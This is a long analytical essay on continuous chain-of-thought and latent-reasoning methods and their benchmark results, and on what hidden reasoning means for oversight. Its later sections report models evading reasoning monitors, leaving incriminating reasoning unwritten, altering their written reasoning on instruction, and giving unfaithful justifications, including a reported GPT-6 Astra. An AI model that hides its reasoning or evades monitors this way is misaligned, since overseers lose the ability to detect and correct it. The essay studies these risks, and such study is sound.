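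The baseline is also weak. In the *SynAdapt* tests, the original Qwen model averaged 57.6% on five benchmarks that included two AIME exams, so the baseline's 23.5% on MATH is far below what the model can do when it reasons at length. Tan and colleagues did not train the explicit CoT model with reinforcement learning, which would probably have helped it too.

A later comparison on MATH-500 is more favourable to CoLaR. With Llama 8B, explicit CoT scored 54.6% with 168 tokens. CoLaR scored 45.8% with 68 latents after supervised training. After GRPO, it scored 52.4%, or 96% of explicit CoT's accuracy, with 18 latents. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, CoLaR scored 37.5% and explicit CoT scored 35.7%.

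These are among the best results for so few latents, but they don't include a model trained to answer directly. Rewarding short chains could also teach a model to answer without relying on its latents, and Tan and colleagues did not test removing them.

In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt and colleagues (2025) introduce the randomness differently, by feeding the model a weighted mixture of token embeddings with added noise. This let them train models with up to eight billion parameters to use chains of hundreds of latents, without written traces to copy. Their models matched text-trained ones on the first attempt and did better when allowed 32 attempts. However, the best results came from models that were trained with mixtures but wrote ordinary text at inference, which loses the benefit of shorter reasoning.

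In *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Yue and colleagues (2025) still sample a token at every step but blend its embedding with the previous hidden state. At first the blend is almost entirely the token's embedding, and training gradually adds more of the hidden state. The sampled tokens provide the variety and the probabilities that reinforcement learning needs, but this method also keeps one step per token.

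### Choosing latents from a fixed vocabulary

Picking a token removes small errors, because the next pass receives an exact embedding. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), which gives latents the same property by restricting them to 10,000 fixed vectors. DLR is no longer continuous CoT, but it is meant to solve the same problem. The model chooses each latent as it would choose a word, so it can be trained with ordinary teacher forcing and reinforcement learning.

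Most of the work goes into building the vocabulary. Chang, Liu and colleagues turn each written trace into a picture of the text and pass it to the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text from images. The encoder produces far fewer vectors than the trace has tokens. Each of these vectors, h_i, is then replaced by the nearest entry in the vocabulary:

a_i = argmin_k ‖h_i + ε_i − c_k‖

Here c_k is entry k, a_i is the index of the chosen entry, and ε_i is random noise that causes more entries to be used. A decoder reconstructs the original text from the chosen entries, which trains the entries to preserve the text's content. This stage used about a million traces.

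The language model then receives the 10,000 entries as new tokens. It first learns how they relate to text, then learns to produce them before an answer, and finally goes through reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the final answer and the format, with a bonus if another language model can find the right answer from the decoded latents.

Chang, Liu and colleagues tested DLR on MATH-500 with three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text. Unlike most tests on MATH, theirs includes a model trained to answer directly. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of reasoning steps in brackets.

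| Training | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.8 | 29.4 | 33.5 |
| Explicit CoT | 29.2 (325) | 55.8 (292) | 69.4 (311) |
| DLR before reinforcement learning | 29.4 (27) | 35.4 (28) | 39.8 (27) |
| DLR | 34.0 (29) | 44.6 (28) | 54.0 (30) |

DLR's 8B model retained 78% of explicit CoT's accuracy with about a tenth of the steps, on traces nearly as long as those on which CODI and C-MTP failed. It achieved 57% of explicit CoT's gain over the no-reasoning baseline, up from 18% before reinforcement learning. Neither baseline received reinforcement learning, so some of that improvement may have come from extra training on the task rather than from DLR's latents.

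The 2B model solves a fifth of these problems when it answers directly, without any reasoning. This makes it more plausible that Llama 1B, though smaller and older, could reach its earlier score of 8% on MATH regardless of what its latents contain.

### Do continuous latents stop improving at 8B?

Chang, Liu and colleagues also compared methods on 1B, 3B and 8B Llama models, using the four grade-school test sets. They report that Coconut and CoLaR improved from 1B to 3B and then levelled off, while DLR kept improving. They take this as evidence that continuous latents limit what a larger model can do.

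The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who show it in a chart without exact scores. Tan and colleagues found that CoLaR's accuracy on GSM8k rose from 40.4% with a 1B model to 70.8% with an 8B model. They did not test a 3B model, so CoLaR could still have improved sharply up to 3B and then levelled off.

The test itself may partly explain the plateau. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama models on GSM8k-Aug, CODI scored 60.8% at 3B and 61.1% at 8B, but explicit CoT also barely improved, from 71.5% to 71.7%. On MATH-500, where there is more room to improve, DLR falls behind explicit CoT as the models get larger. It leads by 5 points at 2B, but trails by 11 at 4B and by 15 at 8B.

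DLR's lead over other latent methods also depends on weak baselines. Chang, Liu and colleagues took their baseline scores from earlier papers, and their 13.3% for CODI on Llama 1B comes from a failed reproduction in the CoLaR paper. Even with reinforcement learning, DLR scored 43.4%, which is lower than CODI's scores with its official code on both structured and semi-natural traces.

DLR gives up the extra capacity of a continuous vector. A choice among 10,000 entries carries about 13 bits, slightly less than a choice among GPT-2's 50,000 tokens. In return, its latents can be decoded into text, though the text is not always a reliable record of the model's reasoning. On a problem asking how many years it takes before a lemon tree starts to earn money, the decoder produced 90 × 1.5 = 135 and then multiplied by 12. The model gave the correct answer, 1, which does not follow from those steps.

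### Repeating layers instead of adding latents

A small latent budget limits how many calculations can build on one another. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, adds passes through the network without adding positions by feeding the output of a block of layers back into the same block at the same position. Coconut instead feeds its output into the next position.

During training, Coconut has to produce its latents one after another, whereas a looped model can process every position of a text together on each loop. Four loops make the computation four times as deep, whether the text has 50 tokens or 5,000.

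Researchers can also include the loops from the start of pretraining. Coconut and CODI add loops to an existing model, which then has to adapt to a new kind of input because its lowest layer has learned from enormous amounts of text to process token embeddings. A model pretrained with loops doesn't have to adapt, and it needs no worked solutions, since every token of ordinary text provides a prediction target.

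Two published families of models take this approach. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 800 billion tokens. Its first and last layers run once, and the block between them repeats. The number of repeats varied during training, so users can choose it at inference. Extra repeats improved results on reasoning tests. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Rui-Jie Zhu et al., 2025) describes the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It reports results comparable to those of ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters.

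Huginn and Ouro still generate text one token at a time, so they can write out long solutions and avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from replacing a trace. But looping alone does not shorten the trace, and it increases the compute needed for each token.

### LOTUS: loops that replace the trace

Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, use loops to replace written reasoning. Their method, LOTUS, adds loops to an already pretrained Llama model, so it does not test the benefits of pretraining with them. It places 150 empty positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each reasoning step. The whole model then runs over all of these positions six times:

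h^(t) = F(E + h^(t−1) | Q)

E holds the learned starting vectors for the 150 positions, h^(t) is their hidden states after loop t, Q is the question, and F is a full pass through the model. Each loop can revise every position, whereas a Coconut latent doesn't change once the model produces it.

After the last loop, the model's usual output layer has to predict the correct trace token from each position. For Bella's problem, the first block would predict the tokens of "18 × 12 = 216", the second those of "216 − 6 × 12 = 144", and so on. The total loss adds this to the usual loss on the answer:

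L = L_answer + λ L_step

C-MTP also predicts several tokens independently, which can produce mixtures such as "12 −" that belong to no solution. LOTUS avoids this problem at inference because it never picks those tokens and instead generates the answer directly from the hidden states, which the model has computed together.

The main results are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8k, where the model scored 38.3% without reasoning:

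| Method | Structured: accuracy (%) | Reasoning time (ms) | Semi-natural: accuracy (%) | Reasoning time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit CoT | 71.5 | 339 | 68.41 | 964 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT's decoder | 62.3 | 163 | – | – |
| LOTUS | 70.0 | 133 | 68.13 | 141 |

LOTUS retained 98% of explicit CoT's accuracy on structured traces and over 99% on semi-natural ones. These are the strongest results on short traces in this section, and they do not depend on reinforcement learning. Both the target for every token and the loops help. Without any loss on the trace, the looped model still scored 63.3%, slightly more than CODI with the decoder.

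Scores rose with the number of loops used in training, from 14.6% with two loops to 52.6% with four and 68.1% with five. Running the six-loop model for a seventh loop did not improve its score. Nearly all GSM8k solutions have six steps or fewer, so the number of loops needed may grow with the number of dependent steps, but Fan and colleagues did not test this on longer problems.

LOTUS saves time but uses more computation. Its six loops over 150 positions make 900 position updates, while a structured trace has about 27 tokens. When a single H100 processor handles one question at a time, most of the extra work uses capacity that would otherwise be idle. A busy server has less spare capacity, so the time saved would probably be smaller.

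The number and size of the blocks are also fixed before training. If a solution has more than six steps, the model writes the rest as text. A 350-token trace would need at least 14 blocks of the current size, and a 2,700-token trace would need more than 100.

### Results on traces of thousands of tokens

Xie and colleagues' comparison of written reasoning with Latent-SFT and Latent-GRPO, which also covers AIME and GPQA, is still the best evidence at this length. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the number of reasoning steps in brackets. The last row adds the gate that switches between latents and text.

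| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written traces | 67.40 (2,662) | 13.39 (6,423) | 6.77 (6,550) | 32.07 (3,555) |
| Written traces, then GRPO | 75.15 (2,982) | 16.61 (7,500) | 19.79 (6,815) | 38.25 (4,568) |
| Latent-SFT | 64.85 (1,070) | 6.67 (1,651) | 6.61 (1,299) | 29.67 (1,214) |
| Latent-GRPO | 80.40 (929) | 26.56 (2,548) | 23.23 (1,735) | 36.68 (1,384) |
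| Latent-GRPO with a gate | 82.28 (909) | 26.89 (2,279) | 25.81 (1,724) | 38.55 (1,272) |

Before reinforcement learning, latent reasoning was only half as accurate as written reasoning on AIME 2024. Afterwards, it was more accurate on all three mathematics tests and used about a third as many steps. The gate added between 0.3 and 2.6 points, so most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

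The comparison covers only one model and comes from researchers who were developing a latent method. It also doesn't include a model trained to answer directly. The latent models still take roughly 900 to 2,500 sequential steps, far more than the handful that CODI or LOTUS uses.

The other approaches have not reached this length. LOTUS and the original SLT have results only on grade-school traces, and DLR has reached about 300 tokens. Huginn and Ouro can write long solutions, but their loops add to the written text rather than replace it.

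## Judging whether latent reasoning will be widely deployed

A developer whose model already reasons well in text would switch to latent reasoning only if it gave better answers at the same cost, or equally good answers faster or more cheaply. These gains would also have to outweigh more expensive training, changes to the serving software and the loss of reasoning that people can read. On the published evidence, continuous CoT rarely offers enough to justify switching, partly because written reasoning can also be made much shorter.

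### Shorter text as the competitor

Papers on continuous CoT usually compare the speed of latents with that of the written traces behind them. A developer could also train the model on terser traces. The scores that Yerram and colleagues report for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on GSM8k allow a direct comparison:

| Reasoning | Steps, sentence traces | Accuracy (%) | Steps, equation traces | Accuracy (%) |
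|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text (CoT-SFT) | 70 | 53.68 | 27 | 61.94 |
| C-MTP-2 | 34 | 43.49 | 12 | 53.30 |
| CODI | 6 | 47.82 | 6 | 53.03 |

Replacing sentences with equations in the reasoning traces removed 61% of the tokens and raised accuracy by eight points. C-MTP-2 on sentence traces takes more steps than writing out the equations, and its accuracy is 18 points lower. CODI is the fastest, but replacing 27 written tokens with six latents lowers accuracy by nine points. On traces this short, it saves a fraction of a second per problem.

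This option requires a compact notation for the task. Grade-school arithmetic has one, but planning a software change or weighing a legal argument has no obvious equivalent. Even so, ordinary solutions are often longer than necessary. After Llama was fine-tuned on its own correct MATH solutions, it wrote solutions less than half as long with almost no change in accuracy, though Qwen's became only about 15% shorter.

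Models can also generate text faster without shortening it. Yerram and colleagues point out that multi-token prediction, the technique behind C-MTP, already speeds up speculative decoding, in which a predictor that uses little compute drafts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. The standard acceptance rule preserves output quality. A latent method has to beat this faster text generation too, but most papers leave it out of their speed comparisons.

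### Accuracy at equal compute

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model that wrote equations scored higher than a larger model that used latents to save steps. Llama 3B scored 71.5% on GSM8k by writing equations, while Llama 8B with CODI and the extra decoder scored 64.1%. The computation at each position is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. With about 77 tokens for the question and 13 for the answer, the 3B model processes 117 positions and the 8B model 96, so the 3B model uses about half the computation.

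If the 3B model had to write a longer trace of 350 tokens, it would need nearly twice as much computation as the 8B model with ten latents. The latents would then be worth using if they preserved most of the accuracy, but CODI and C-MTP lost most of it on traces of that length.

The savings could also be used to make more attempts. In tests by Wang, Peng and colleagues, CODI with 128 attempts at each MATH-500 problem found the right answer more than twice as often as the text model did on its first attempt. The text model gained even more from extra attempts. More attempts help only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer.

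### Costs in training and serving

Continuous CoT is hardest to introduce during pretraining. An ordinary model can train on thousands of prediction targets from a 4,000-token text in a single pass. If every position depended on the hidden state of the previous position, the same text would take thousands of sequential passes. Even CODI's six latents made a training step take 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as C-MTP's.

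Slower training steps also limit how much a model can learn before its developer needs to release it. Training runs rarely last more than about six months, because hardware and methods keep improving. If each batch takes twice as long, the model trains on half as many batches in that time. Larger batches can make up some of the difference, but beyond a certain size the extra examples add little.

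Reinforcement learning is more favourable to latents. A text model also has to generate its attempts one token at a time, so using ten latents in place of 350 tokens would make generating attempts much faster. Once CoLaR has sampled its latents, they are fixed inputs, so the training update can process the whole attempt in a single pass, as with text. But to train Coconut's or CODI's latents through the final answer, the developer would have to run the chain in order again and backpropagate through every step.

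This matters because developers now spend far more than they used to on training after pretraining. Until recently, they spent about a hundred times as much on pretraining as on everything after it. The figures xAI gave when it announced Grok 4 in 2025 seemed to imply that it had spent about the same amount on each.

A model that reasons in fewer positions needs less computation and a smaller key-value cache, so one processor can serve more conversations at once. CODI would keep this advantage on a busy server, but LOTUS might not, because it saves time by doing more computation in parallel. Software that expects each step to return a token would need changes to support either method.

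### The arguments for and against a switch

"Neuralese" is AI safety researchers' term for reasoning in long chains of internal vectors that people cannot read. The usual argument that developers will adopt it starts with the large amount of information a model loses each time it picks a token. Some of that information may be useless, but it would be surprising if the language people developed to talk to one another were also the best medium for a neural network's reasoning.

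A related argument is that, in the limit, a model that can both reason in vectors and write text can do everything a text-only model can, and can use vectors whenever they work better. It may also be easier to train a good sequence of reasoning steps into the weights than to teach a model to write useful notes for itself. However, neither point shows that developers can find those weights at an acceptable cost.

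One argument against wide deployment is that written language gives a model an exceptionally good start. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains that models learn to reason in text partly by reading people who do the same, including their false starts and corrections. No comparable collection of human reasoning exists in latent form. The model must also produce an essay, a program or an email, so it would eventually have to translate its latent reasoning into text.

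The history of recurrent networks is discouraging too. Researchers have known since 1994 that training signals become unstable as they pass through many recurrent steps. Transformers replaced recurrent networks in language modelling largely because they can process a whole text in parallel. If there were an easy way to train long recurrences efficiently, someone would probably have found it by now. Most published attempts to add continuous CoT to transformers have used models with no more than eight billion parameters.

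Readable reasoning also has commercial value. Users can see why a model misunderstood an instruction and rewrite their prompt. Developers can use it to find gaps in a model's skills, and some train their models on written reasoning about safety rules. A latent model would have to perform well enough to make up for losing these uses.

I would put more weight on the objections about training, because they concern what a developer can actually build and pay for.

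The growth of reinforcement learning is the strongest response to doubts that latent reasoning will be widely deployed, because it shifts compute to the training stage where latents add the least compute. Latent-GRPO's results on a 7B model suggest that reinforcement learning can make latents competitive with text, at least when each latent replaces only a few tokens.

### How much hidden reasoning counts as neuralese

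Forecasts about neuralese depend on how it is defined. One approach is to count how many serial operations (calculations that can't start until the previous one finishes) a model can do before it must produce text. One proposed threshold is 10,000. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from 2025, has 94 layers with about five such operations each, or about 470 in a forward pass.

Counting five operations per layer for GPT-2 as well gives the following figures:

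| Model | Serial operations before the next text token |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, answering directly | 60 |
| GPT-2 with Coconut, six latents | 420 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, writing text | 470 |
| A model of that depth, running every layer twice | 940 |
| A model of that depth, with six latents | 3,290 |
| A model of that depth, with 21 latents | 10,340 |

Coconut on GPT-2 thus does less serial hidden computation than a large text model does before each word. But in a large model, about 20 latents would be enough to cross the threshold.

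Three prediction markets gave relevant odds in late 2025. In one, Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, asked "Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?", and traders put the chance at 47%. His definition of text-based reasoning allows up to 100,000 serial operations without text. A model as deep as Qwen3-235B-A22B would exceed that limit only after 212 latents, so a frontier model could use CODI with six latents and stay within it.

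Another market's estimate for the first public release of a model with "neuralese recurrence" was 11 October 2027. That date depends heavily on whether a model that repeats a few layers counts. The third market gave a 91% chance that transformers would still lead language modelling by 2026, which is little evidence about latent reasoning because Coconut and looped models are also transformers. All three figures predate the reports about GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

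### What a developer loses when reasoning becomes unreadable

Developers increasingly use a model to monitor an AI agent's actions and often the reasoning the agent writes beforehand. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile and asks frontier developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

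Continuous CoT would remove much of the text that a CoT monitor reads. The essay *Reflections on Neuralese* explains why latents are hard to translate back into text. A latent is most useful when it holds information that picking a token would discard, so looking up the nearest token misses that information. Most possible vectors also lie far from any token embedding, and some may have no short description in words.

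A translator that instead learns to guess the situation that produced a latent could miss what the latent means. The same request for secure code might lead to one latent that means "write this faithfully" and another that means "deceive the user", and a translator that recovers only the request would give the same reading for both. SIM-CoT's decoder does better on arithmetic, where it learns from correct steps, but nobody has a comparable set of labelled examples of a model's hidden intentions. C-MTP avoids the problem only because it builds its latents from chosen tokens.

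Written reasoning is not a complete record either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had affected the answer. The Brazilian magazine also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only a model's actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases or explain the result, so the result may not hold more widely. It still shows that a plausible explanation can mislead a monitor.

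Shortening the text can also make it less useful for monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) experimented on models with deliberately degraded reasoning, including one that compression had made less monitorable. They added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, and monitorability improved in every case. A developer who chooses terse text may therefore be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. The method rewards written reasoning, so it would not directly apply to latents.

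### The report about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, citing an unnamed source with knowledge of the model's development. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, writes that only part of the model uses the method. OpenAI has not published the design, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still referred to "architecture rumors" eight days later.

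Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) notes in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post.

Several safety researchers were alarmed. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of expletives. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he feared that OpenAI could now increase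 the recurrence massively. Greenblatt likewise worried that later models might do nearly all their reasoning out of sight.

### Is looping any different from adding layers?

Pachocki's defence is that what matters is how much a model can compute before it writes something down. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

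A looped model that passes data through eight layers, counting repeats, can do about as much consecutive hidden computation as an ordinary eight-layer model. GPT-3 had 96 layers, twice as many as the largest GPT-2, and few people treated that as a threat to oversight. By this reasoning, a modest increase in depth from loops should be no more alarming than the same increase from new layers.

The argument is sound for a model whose depth is known and fixed, but it is less reassuring about future models. Looping reuses a model's existing parameters, so a developer can increase depth without the extra memory that new layers would need. OpenAI has also never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot calculate Pachocki's ratio.

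Looping has a practical limit because each loop uses computation that could go to more written tokens. Astral Codex Ten infers that OpenAI found the best balance at a small number of loops. That balance could change if training made each loop more useful, or if shorter response times became more valuable.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that would make such changes easier to track. The measure estimates how much serial computation a system can do without readable text, based on the system's architecture, training recipe and intended deployment settings. A developer could calculate it before training and commit to a ceiling. Redwood presents it as a complement to monitorability tests, because it does not show what a model uses that serial computation for.

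### Why Astra is not evidence for continuous CoT

If The Information is right, Astra loops through its layers a few times at one position in the text, then still picks a token and reads it back. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* also distinguishes this from recurrence across positions, which Coconut uses. Each latent in Coconut adds another full pass of hidden computation, so the hidden chain grows with the number of latents. In a looped model that writes tokens, the limit on hidden computation between tokens stays the same however long the trace becomes.

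The case would show that a frontier developer found some extra hidden computation worthwhile when it could keep parallel pretraining and a written trace, but not that latents can replace the trace. We also don't know whether OpenAI tried continuous CoT and rejected it or never tried it.

Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models, whatever the cause. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, which describes decreases in monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests. When Astra misbehaved, its written reasoning contained less incriminating information. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning, only calls to software tools.

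The system card also reports a large rise in controllability, a model's ability to change its written reasoning when told to. According to Financial Express, Astra followed 60.9% of such instructions when its traces were 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol had followed 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. High controllability is a warning sign because a model could use it to keep something out of its written reasoning. But models can be highly controllable without recurrence, and OpenAI has not published results for an otherwise identical model without loops. The monitoring results therefore don't show how much of the decline, if any, came from the architecture.

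### What developers have reported since October

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined these causes more broadly. It found that models do more without written reasoning when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, or after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. Pachocki and co-authors describe both measures as imperfect, but they expect more capable models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

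Cost adds to this pressure. The Russian business magazine Инк reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long reasoning could sometimes match a more capable model with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A developer serving millions of requests would have to pay for that extra computation every day to make monitoring easier.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed later that month. According to its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. On 2 December, AISI researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

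One of AISI's tests measures how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics-competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. These times are estimates of difficulty, and the test does not separate the effect of looping from that of a better base model. Still, a model that can do this much internally has less need to write down its reasoning, even without being given latents.

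These findings weaken one safety argument against latent reasoning. If written traces become less informative anyway, a developer gives up less by removing them. The loss would still be substantial today because, as Mowshowitz notes, monitors can catch some sabotage and escape attempts when they see both the reasoning and the actions.

### What the MATH results say about frontier models

CODI scored 8% to 10% on MATH with Llama 1B, but we can predict almost nothing from that result about how a frontier model would score. A larger model does far more computation in each latent and can solve harder problems without any latents. It could score well on MATH even if its latents contributed nothing, so a useful test would need problems that the model can solve with a written chain of thought but not by answering directly.

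The performance gap between latent and written reasoning is more informative. It remained when CODI was trained on far more data, and most of Qwen's lead over Llama in written reasoning disappeared when the models used latent reasoning instead. Even on a 7B model, Coconut and CODI did no better than a model trained only on answers.

Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that a laboratory could not use CODI or C-MTP to replace several hundred of an existing model's reasoning tokens with ten latents without losing much accuracy. They are weaker evidence against milder compression, which worked for Latent-GRPO on a 7B model specialized in mathematics. A frontier laboratory could try the same approach with a larger model, more varied problems and much more reinforcement learning.

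The experiments provide the least evidence about models that learn to use latents during pretraining. All the continuous-CoT models tested on MATH started as text models, and a few epochs of fine-tuning may be too little to teach them a new way of reasoning. Pretraining with latents would be expensive, but a frontier laboratory could afford experiments that university researchers cannot, and it might not publish the results. The public learned of Astra's reported design from an unnamed source, so the lack of published successes at that scale is weak evidence that none exist.
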